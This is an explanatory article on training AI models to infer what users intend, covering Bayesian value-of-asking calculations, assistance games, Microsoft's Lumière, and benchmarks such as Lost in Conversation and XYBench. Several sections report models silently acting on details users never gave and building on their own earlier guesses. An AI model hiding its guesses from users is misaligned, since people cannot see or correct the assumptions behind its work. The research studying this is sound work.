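# Training AI models to infer human intentions from conversation, video and computer use

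## What it takes to infer an intention

Intention inference means working out what a person wants to bring about from what they say and do. People do it constantly with one another, and AI systems now have to do it too, because most of them take instructions in ordinary language. People ask a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply, to answer questions, edit files or operate other software for them. Their requests rarely include everything the model needs to know to do this well, so it has to work out the rest, ask, or guess.

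Developers try to make models better at inferring intentions by training them on records of what people wanted, taken from conversations, private notes, speech, video and computer activity. A central question is whether this training makes models less likely to act on unsupported assumptions about users. The research borrows the idea of theory of mind from psychology, where it means the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone based on what they say and do. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about other minds. These methods represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in.

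### Request, intention and assumption

Suppose someone preparing a document tells an assistant, "Make the figure smaller." The request is those four words, and the intention is what the person wants to achieve with them. The figure may take up too much of the page, or its file may be too large to send. If nothing shows which of these the person meant, a system that halves the width without asking or telling the person makes an unwarranted assumption, meaning that it acts on a detail the evidence does not settle. The assumption is unwarranted even if the person is happy with the result, because the system was only lucky.

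*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways that research agents, systems that look up material and write a report on it, respond to a request that lacks a needed detail. An agent may answer without recognising the gap, answer under an assumption that it states, or stop and ask. Only the first response hides the guess from the user. A stated assumption may still be wrong, but the user can see it and correct it.

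*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the words allow several readings, from cases where the problem is clear but information needed to solve it is missing. A request to make something "smaller" is ambiguous because it could refer to dimensions or file size. Once the person has settled on dimensions, the system still does not know how much smaller. Missing values like this are harder to notice because the wording doesn't have competing readings that would reveal them, and a model can fill them in silently. In a long conversation, that early guess then shapes every later turn. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) covers both cases by defining a request as underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The word "essential" excludes minor details, such as a caption's font, that a system does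 not need to ask about.

### Why people leave things out

Part of the answer is effort. The linguist George Zipf argued in 1949 that a speaker would save most work by using one short word for every meaning, while a listener would prefer a separate word for each, and that languages settle in between. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, put a related idea on firmer ground with information theory. Write H[M] for a listener's average uncertainty about the intended meaning, measured in bits, and H[M|C] for the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. Whenever context is informative,

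H[M] > H[M|C].

An efficient speaker gives only the information that the context doesn't provide, so anyone who reads the message without the context will find it ambiguous. For example, "run" is ambiguous on its own but clear at a baseball game.

Piantadosi and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that speaker and listener have similar models of language and the world, and the same ability to use the context. AI systems often don't meet this condition. A colleague looking over the writer's shoulder can see a figure spilling into the margin, but an assistant may receive only the text of the request. A message that was efficient for the colleague is then too short for the assistant.

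Psychologists describe the shared part as common ground. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a man mentions "my dogs", and he and his listener have to reach the mutual belief that he means his feet. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), pairs of students built up common ground while separated by an opaque screen. One student had to get the other to put twelve abstract shapes in the right order, six times over. One began by describing a shape as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round called it just the ice skater. The students aimed for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Speakers sometimes offered a description they suspected was inadequate and let the listener query or repair it, because that took the pair less effort in total.

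On this account, it is reasonable to start with a short request because the speaker expects the listener to object if it is inadequate. An assistant that never objects fails to do its part. Human listeners sometimes fail too, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that they may feign understanding to avoid the extra steps. People also leave out details when the task is simple. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had a complete instruction to pass on through a chat window and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

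Effort and context cover the cases in which people know what they want, but often they don't know yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral draft and asks for a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, and the user cannot say. The user finds a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and only then recognises the goal, an essay that is restrained in emotion but still personally revealing. The assistant could bring out this goal by offering options to react to, but not by asking questions at the start, because the user had not yet formed it.

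There are also gaps in what people say that have no intention behind them. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) points out that turning ordinary language into a formal specification often means choosing among alternatives the speaker was indifferent to. In those cases, a good assistant picks one of the alternatives.

### The inference, and what a question is worth

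Bayes' rule gives the standard form for the inference:

P(goal | words, context) ∝ P(words | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of each goal in this context before the person said anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would choose these words. To get the probability of each goal given the request, the system multiplies the two terms for each goal and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The same calculation can start from actions instead of words, an approach researchers call inverse planning.

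To choose between acting on its current belief and asking the user a question, the system needs to estimate the value of asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines this value as the best outcome the system can expect once it has the user's answer, averaged over the answers the user might give, minus the best outcome it can expect by acting now. The system should ask if this value exceeds the penalty for asking.

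The definition depends on how much an answer would improve the result, rather than how much uncertainty it would remove. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and either answer would reduce uncertainty. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, knowing the wood would improve it more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to methods that choose whichever question most reduces uncertainty, because that question may have no bearing on the task.

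The figure request, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the words alone imply a 0.7 probability that the person means dimensions and a 0.3 probability that they mean file size. A right guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.25 for the user's time and patience. Guessing "dimensions" has an expected score of 0.70. The user's answer would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.30, which is slightly more than the 0.25 subtracted for asking.

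Suppose the system can now also see the screen, where an upload has just failed with an error message. Suppose too that this error would appear with probability 0.9 if the person wanted a smaller file, and 0.1 if they wanted smaller dimensions. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for file size and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for dimensions. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives file size a probability of 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

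| | Words alone | Words and upload error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dimensions | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Probability of file size | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Expected outcome of the best guess now | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Expected outcome after an answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of asking | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Cost of the question | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act on file size |

The error message reverses the system's best guess and makes the question no longer worth asking. Developers can reduce wrong guesses by giving the system richer evidence about what the person is doing or by making it better at asking, but neither removes all risk. The system that compresses the file will still be wrong about one time in five, which is a good reason for it to tell the user what it assumed.

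Whether the system should ask also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a wrong guess overwrote the only copy of the figure and counted as −1, acting on the upload error would have an expected value of only 0.59. Asking would then add 0.41, more than the 0.25 penalty for a question, so the system should ask after all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count a correction as information too, so when the user can easily fix a mistake, acting first and being corrected may be better than asking. If the user cannot answer, like the essay writer with no tone in mind, asking adds nothing and still incurs the penalty.

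A real system cannot list every goal a person might have, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a handful of candidate intentions in plain words and score how well each fits the conversation so far. This method only approximates Bayes' rule, and a goal that the model never proposes receives no probability.

### Assistance games and the model of the person

Asking is one of several ways to learn a goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a more general framework, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, a number that measures how well things go for the human. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does.

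The framework grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour by assuming that they pursue those goals efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in applying that method directly. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn the goal of getting coffee for itself instead of for the person. The shared reward fixes this. Second, efficient behaviour is poor teaching. Someone who quickly makes a cup in front of the robot has not shown it where the spare coffee is.

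A small game about office supplies illustrates how a person can teach a robot their preferences. The person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person slightly prefers staples, valuing a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that initially considered every preference equally likely and took this choice at face value would infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot can infer that they value the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

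*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on assistance games used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals.

A deeper difficulty than size is that the inference depends on a theory of human behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that the machine's update depends on the human's entire policy, meaning how that person would behave under every goal they might have. The likelihood term in Bayes' rule encodes this theory, and if the theory is wrong, the system can become confident of the wrong goal. In the figure example, suppose the upload error was left over from another task and was equally likely whatever the person wanted. The correct probability for dimensions is then still 0.7, but the system assigns 0.79 to file size, acts on that belief, and is right only 30% of the time. Asking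 would have scored 0.75 after the penalty for asking, and the answer would have exposed the mistake, but the system's false confidence kept it from asking.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of error in simulations. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further off. A system built to assume sensible planning infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

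*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. The proof, however, needs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happened to observe. The paper also proves that the expected error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the human model under a milder assumption, roughly that making an option more valuable to someone never makes them less inclined to choose it. This assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, but it held for many of the natural biases the paper tested. The objection is therefore serious but not fatal, and it gives designers a reason to improve their models of people. Until they do, there is also reason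 to be cautious about acting on inferred goals, because *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a machine with a wrong model sometimes does better to follow the person's orders than to act on its own inference.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection to assistance games, which assume that a person has a true set of preferences to discover. It argues that no such set exists if human values cannot be measured on a common scale. This hardly matters for a request about a figure, but it matters more for the essay writer, whose preference formed in response to the assistant's drafts.

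### An early attempt: Lumière

Microsoft Research had run into several of these problems two decades before. Its Lumière project, which began in 1993, tried to infer the goals of people using the Excel spreadsheet program. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype built on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities that experts had estimated. It covered about 40 problems a user might have. The evidence included searches through several menus, sudden pauses, undone actions and the words of any typed question. Older actions counted for less. When the probability that the user needed help passed a threshold that the user could adjust, a small window offered help.

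Before building it, the team ran an experiment in which experts secretly played the part of the help system, watching Excel users' screens from another room and typing advice. The experts could often work out what someone was doing, but they were usually unsure, and their mistakes tended to reinforce themselves. Users took bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, even though their own advice had caused it, and gave more of the same advice. With practice they became more cautious and phrased their guesses conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...".

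A descendant of the prototype shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, best known for its paperclip character. It covered up to thousands of goals in each program but used much less evidence for each guess than the prototype did. It kept no lasting profile of the user, looked only at the most recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. The team had also explored the value of asking users about their goals, but the Excel prototype only watched and waited for queries.

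### Where training comes in

Experts supplied Lumière's probabilities by hand, whereas a language model learns to infer intentions in training. A few training methods recur throughout the research.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on examples of good replies so that it produces similar ones. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of example on a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user over five rounds and learns the user's tastes from the choices made. One version of the model was trained on the user's true choices. The other was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because there was little evidence in the early rounds. On new cases, the second version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the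 time and the first 69%, while the model without fine-tuning was close to chance. This test favours the version trained to imitate the ideal assistant. But that version's uncertainty also followed the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30, which is more relevant to deciding when to ask the user a question. Training on intention labels, which record what a person really wanted, teaches a model the right answer but not how confident the evidence should make it.

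Preference training uses pairs of replies, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce replies like the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a model judge, a second language model that grades the reply, for instance by checking whether a description of a picture includes a detail the user wanted.

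Much then depends on when the judge scores the model. Kim and colleagues observe that common training methods use a next-turn reward, which scores a complete output in a single turn as if the request already contained every important detail. In the figure example, resizing the image at once earns 0.70 on average. A clarifying question produces no figure, so it earns nothing if the judge scores only finished work, even though the conversation would end with 0.75 after the deduction for asking. Even if the guess had only a 50% chance of being right, it would earn 0.50 on average and the question would still earn zero, so the model learns to answer at once, however weak its evidence. A reward based on how the conversation turns out would give the question credit for the better figure that follows.

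## How often models act on details nobody gave them

If training rewards an immediate answer, models should tend to answer before they know enough. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured how much this lowers performance in 15 language models as their developers had released them. Philippe Laban and three colleagues gave each model the same tasks twice, once with the whole instruction in a single message and once with it spread over several. The average score was 39% lower when the details came gradually, an effect the researchers named Lost in Conversation.

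### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks, which are standard test sets with fixed scoring. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. The researchers split this into five pieces. The first contains only the goal, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four give the fight with his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions melting will say three.

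The first piece states the general goal. The later ones have to make sense in any order, and together the pieces have to contain everything in the original instruction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed how to split each instruction, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results. They kept an instruction only if models given all its pieces in one message scored at least 80% of what they scored on the original. This left 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, producing commands for other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations.

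In most of the tasks, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. This simulated user had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. If the tested model asked about a missing detail, the simulated user could supply it. The tested model had basic materials, such as the database layout, but was not warned that more details were coming. Another component sorted its replies into seven types, including clarifying questions, general discussion and full attempts at an answer. The conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the user had nothing left to reveal. On tasks with a right answer, a wrong guess therefore carried no direct penalty, and the model could try again.

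Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. A third format listed all the pieces in one message, to check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them. Models kept 95.1% of the score they got from the original wording when they received the list, but only 61% when the same pieces were spread over several turns.

The 39% drop in the paper's abstract is 100% minus that 61%. The researchers calculated the 61% by expressing each model's score on each task with the details spread out as a percentage of its score with the complete instruction, then averaging the percentages. The paper's first figure gives the drop as 35% without showing how it was calculated, and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or 28% of the starting score. The scores in the paper's main table reproduce the 39% and show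 an average fall of about 27 points on a 100-point scale.

The experiment scored only the answers, so these numbers don't measure the share of conversations in which a model made an unwarranted assumption. The timing of the answers is more direct evidence. In the database query and software command tasks, models usually attempted a full answer in the first turn, when they had been given little more than the general goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time when given the complete instruction at once and 46% of the time when given the details gradually.

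### Ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to do some tasks, or that it still can but succeeds less often. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the ten scores each model got on the same instruction:

ability = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

If a model's average over ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%, it may have lost ability or become less reliable. It would have lost ability if it now solved six of them every time and never solved the other four. If it instead solved nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, its best runs would be as good as before and only its reliability would have fallen.

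The results were much closer to the second case. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the details were spread out, good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The ability measure is generous, because on a task with a right answer, a model gets nearly full credit for an instruction if it succeeds in about two of ten attempts. The average score is more useful to someone who has the conversation only once.

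Part of the variation comes from randomness in how a model chooses its words, which developers can reduce. Reducing it shrank GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instructions were complete. When the details were spread across the conversation, a gap of about 30 points remained even after the researchers also reduced the simulated user's randomness. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

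The researchers attribute much of the poor performance to early answers. Models averaged 64.4 when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation, and 30.9 when they did so in the first fifth. These figures cover only coding and arithmetic, where the timing varied enough to compare. The link is also only a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered sooner on different kinds of problem.

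The answers also contain signs of earlier guesses. Correct programs from the gradual conversations averaged 850 characters, against 668 for correct programs written from complete instructions. The researchers attribute the extra length to models adding new details to their previous answer without removing what they had assumed. Translation showed no comparable loss. Each turn only added sentences to translate, so it did not invalidate the earlier translation the way a new condition can invalidate an earlier program.

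Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others. Smaller steps didn't help either. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, cutting an instruction into just two pieces produced the effect.

### Is the early guess the mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that an early, tentative answer is often reasonable. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid evasive replies, and many users would rather see a first attempt than answer a series of questions. A real user can correct a wrong guess, but the simulated user in Lost in Conversation only supplies the next detail. If the model says Jay needs three hours and the user then mentions melting, the model may assume that the user accepts everything else in its answer.

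Liu and colleagues divide the model's performance into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's skill at a task once the intention is clear, and the second is how well it infers the intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the model keeps its skill but fails to infer the intention. They also argue that larger models and better training alone cannot fix this, because the model cannot recover information the user left out.

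That last argument holds for the first turn of the test but not for the final one. By then the simulated user has stated every detail, and models do well when they get the same details as a list, so missing information can't explain the lower score at the end. The most likely cause is the model's own earlier answers.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them, using five examples from each task. One rule is to collect the facts and numbers the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies.

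The researchers tested this on the four tasks with right or wrong answers and put the pieces in a logical order, so the new scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Complete request | Details spread out | Details spread out, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
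| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper gives GPT-5.2's average for complete requests as 92.7, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried summarising the conversation, which gave 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves facts the user mentioned earlier, which gave 56.5. The original experiment tested a simpler remedy on the same four tasks. Having the user repeat all the details at the end raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 50.4 to 66.5. Repeating them at every turn raised it to 61.8, and is more realistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

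The mediator gets no extra information from the user. It helps by gathering what the user said and leaving out what the assistant made up, so its success supports the original finding that models keep relying on their own guesses. Its success offers less support for Liu and colleagues' claim that the mediator adapts to how a particular person expresses things, because the sample rules they publish are general and the test had only one kind of simulated user.

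Their criticism of the simulated user is sound, however, and it limits how far the 39% applies to ordinary use. Real users may correct a wrong guess at once, which would reduce the loss. They may also give up or never mention a detail, which would increase it, and Laban and his colleagues think for such reasons that their test probably understates the problem. Neither experiment involved real users or showed how often models disclosed their guesses. Lost in Conversation sorts replies into seven types, but these do not separate answers that state their assumptions from answers that hide them, and only a hidden guess is unwarranted in the sense used here.

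### Users who change their minds

In both experiments, the user wants the same thing throughout. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extended the test to users who change their request along the way. Laban and Neville also worked on the original experiment.

Each conversation is built backwards from its last turn, which completes a request from an existing benchmark so that the benchmark's own scoring still works. From one turn to the next, the user adds a detail, corrects one (first asking for a restaurant in New York, then narrowing it to Brooklyn), or moves to a related task (first finding a restaurant, then booking a table). The main test includes each kind of change twice, which makes seven turns.

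GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the arithmetic problems when it received them in one message and 80.5% after six changes. On database queries it fell from 80% to 71%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82% on arithmetic but only from 75% to 72% on database queries. The researchers also tested web search and software repair. Three models scored zero on software repair in the changing conversations, but the researchers found that several, including GPT-5.1, had hit the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so those zeros are poor evidence about what the models assumed.

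Changes of task lowered scores the most. Two of them cut GPT-5.5's arithmetic score to 87.5%, whereas two corrections left it at 97%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, and had a model judge compare its reply with the real goal. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time with two added details, and 82% of the time with two changes of task. Tracking the goal is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers restated the correct current goal at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with changes of task rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved from a single message.

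A longer conversation could lower scores by itself, so Tack and colleagues varied the number of turns separately from the number of changes, using GPT-5.1 on 200 arithmetic problems.

| Conversation | Turns | Changes to the request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Short conversation | 4 | 3 | 87.0% |
| Same conversation with repeated turns | 7 | 3 | 87.5% |
| More changes | 7 | 6 | 82.0% |

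Adding three turns that changed nothing did not lower the score, but adding three changes lowered it by 5.5 points. This suggests that the changes caused the drop. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference is only 11 problems out of 200, and repeating a turn may also help the model by reminding it what the user said.

In this study, the newer models lost very little performance on arithmetic and database queries when the user only added details and never changed any. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. The next table compares these results with the earlier ones. The arithmetic problems all come from the same benchmark, but Tack and colleagues used a different set of database questions.

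| Experiment | Model | Arithmetic, one message | Arithmetic, details added gradually | Database, one message | Database, details added gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* | GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 46.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 69.6% | 96.3% | 49.4% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

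Newer models don't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 did badly in one test and the slightly older GPT-5.1 did well in the other. The design of the conversations probably matters more. In the later study, the user added details only twice and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which made it clear that the model's last answer rested on incomplete information. That would fit Liu and colleagues' argument that when a user simply continues, models misread it as approval, but none of the three papers tests the effect of wording alone. Web search was an exception, where GPT-5.5 fell from 65% to 46% when the user only added details. The loss depends on the task and on how the user speaks, so no single percentage describes it.

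Tack and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, for fewer than 50 steps on arithmetic conversations of this kind. They used reinforcement learning that gave credit to all the model's replies when the final answer was correct. Accuracy on problems with changing requests rose from 64% to 76%, and accuracy on single messages rose from 94% to 95%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 19.

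This is evidence against the claim that better training cannot help. But the researchers trained and tested the model on the same type of scripted conversation, which continued the same way whatever the model said, so asking a clarifying question would not have helped it. The model learned to follow a user who announces every change, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also make fewer assumptions when a user leaves things out.

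### When the request rests on a mistake

A user can also state a request completely and still not get what they want from a literal answer. *XYBench*, a benchmark released in November 2026, contains 8,115 questions of this kind. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, developed it with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University. In one example, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. It slides because the cupcakes are still too warm, and thickening it won't solve that. Online technical forums call this an XY problem because the person wants X, has decided Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y.

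An assistant that takes such a request literally, for example by simply recommending more cornstarch, adopts the user's assumption that the chosen method suits the goal. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the user has no good reason for the choice. Someone who asks how to extract data from a file with a text-matching pattern may have a good reason not to use the more suitable tool, and an assistant that answers a different question without saying so ignores that possibility. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by answering the question, explaining why the method may fail and offering the alternative.

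Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the questions (6,272) from instructions on the website WikiHow. For each one, it picked a step that beginners get wrong and wrote a question that someone making that mistake might ask. Another 1,557 questions come from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 184 from its sister sites and 102 from the researchers' own collection.

Each question in *XYBench* (Yerukola et al., 2026) has two intention labels, one for the stated request and one for the underlying request that an expert could infer from the context. For the forum questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 derived the labels from the three highest-scored human answers and the answer the asker accepted. GPT-5 then helped remove questions where a literal answer would have been enough. People checked samples of the results and found all five checked items correct for 84% of the sampled Stack Overflow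 questions, but for only 68.5% of those from WikiHow, the largest and least accurate part of the benchmark.

The benchmark scores a reply in three ways:

- **Solutions** records whether the reply includes a solution to the stated request and, separately, one to the underlying request.
- **Emphasis** records which of the two the reply mainly deals with, or whether it balances them.
- **Misconception identification** records whether the reply steers the user towards the underlying goal and away from the mistaken method.

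Ai2 tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, collecting one reply per question from each. On the Stack Overflow questions, between 59% and 71% of each model's replies mentioned a solution to the underlying problem, close to the 67% for top human answers. But only 35% to 41% of each model's replies focused mainly on the underlying goal, compared with 55% of the human answers. GPT-5 mentioned a suitable solution more often than people did (71%) but made it the focus less often (41%).

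The models may recognise the better approach more often than their answers suggest. When the researchers asked them to choose between two answers, the models picked the one focused on the underlying goal 71% to 84% of the time. Choosing is easier than writing, though, because one of the two answers already contains the idea. Adding a request to correct any misconception raised the models' identification of misconceptions on Stack Overflow by 10 to 22 points, but hardly changed the emphasis of their answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found a similar pattern in nine models that handle both images and text. They often went along with a flawed request even though they had the skills to spot the flaw, and requiring them to ask a clarifying question recovered much of the lost performance.

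Several limitations call for caution in comparing the models with people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both produced the labels and judged the replies, and it belongs to the same family as one of the tested models. Two human reviewers agreed with it at least 97.5% of the time on whether a solution appeared, but only 74% to 80% of the time on emphasis, where the gap between models and people is largest. The human answers also had an advantage because the labels came from the highest-scored answers. The models could reply only once, so they could not ask what the person was trying to do and then use the answer.

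XYBench doesn't show how common mistaken requests are, either, because somebody had already mentioned an XY problem in the answers or comments to its Stack Overflow questions. The results describe what models do when a request is already known to be misguided.

### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded most of the leading models in these tests. Lost in Conversation used GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4, and Anthropic from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.5. The percentages may therefore make current models look worse than they are.

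However, newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o-mini on complete requests but scored five points lower when the details came gradually. Recent models are also inconsistent on much simpler prompts that leave nothing out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they completed only 85.8% of the groups without a mistake.

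## Learning from real users' follow-up messages and private notes

The tests in the previous section used scripted users or requests with known flaws, so researchers could compare a model's answer with what the person wanted. Real users don't supply a complete instruction to compare with. To get intention labels from ordinary use, researchers have either inferred them from the user's next message or asked users to note down what they were thinking. Using follow-up messages takes little effort and works on existing conversations. Private notes yield far less data but can capture reactions that users never put into a message.

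### Public chat logs

Most of this research relies on two of the few large public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M holds about as many with a range of models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes how both were collected. WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. Many of its users were therefore testing the models, and their conversations are shorter and contain more ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, which are closer to everyday use.

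The logs record what each side wrote, but not what the user had on the screen, what they did with the answer or whether it helped. If someone leaves after one reply, they may have got what they wanted or given up, and the log looks the same either way.

Neither collection represents users in general. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to recognise which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when the two collections were matched by task, topic, type of follow-up and length, it was right 74.9% of the time. A model trained on one of these collections learns the habits of a particular group of users, as do the simulated users that other researchers train on them.

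### From a complaint to a training pair

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of the follow-up method. It used GPT-4 to check 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to prefer, such as concise and direct answers, and wrote a new reply with that summary in its instructions. In each training pair, the new reply was the preferred response and the reply that had provoked the complaint was the rejected one.

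The detection step was only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The researchers report that the annotators agreed with one another about as well.

Training on the 20,281 pairs improved three small models. One test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 well-defined technical questions on which a model judge compares each answer with a reference model's. The win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. But a second version of Phi 3 reached 30.5% after training on 20,000 pairs in which GPT-4 wrote both answers and picked the better one, without any user feedback. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning from GPT-4's answers. User feedback helped more clearly on test requests from WildChat, where a LLaMA 3 model trained with it beat the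 version trained without it in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%.

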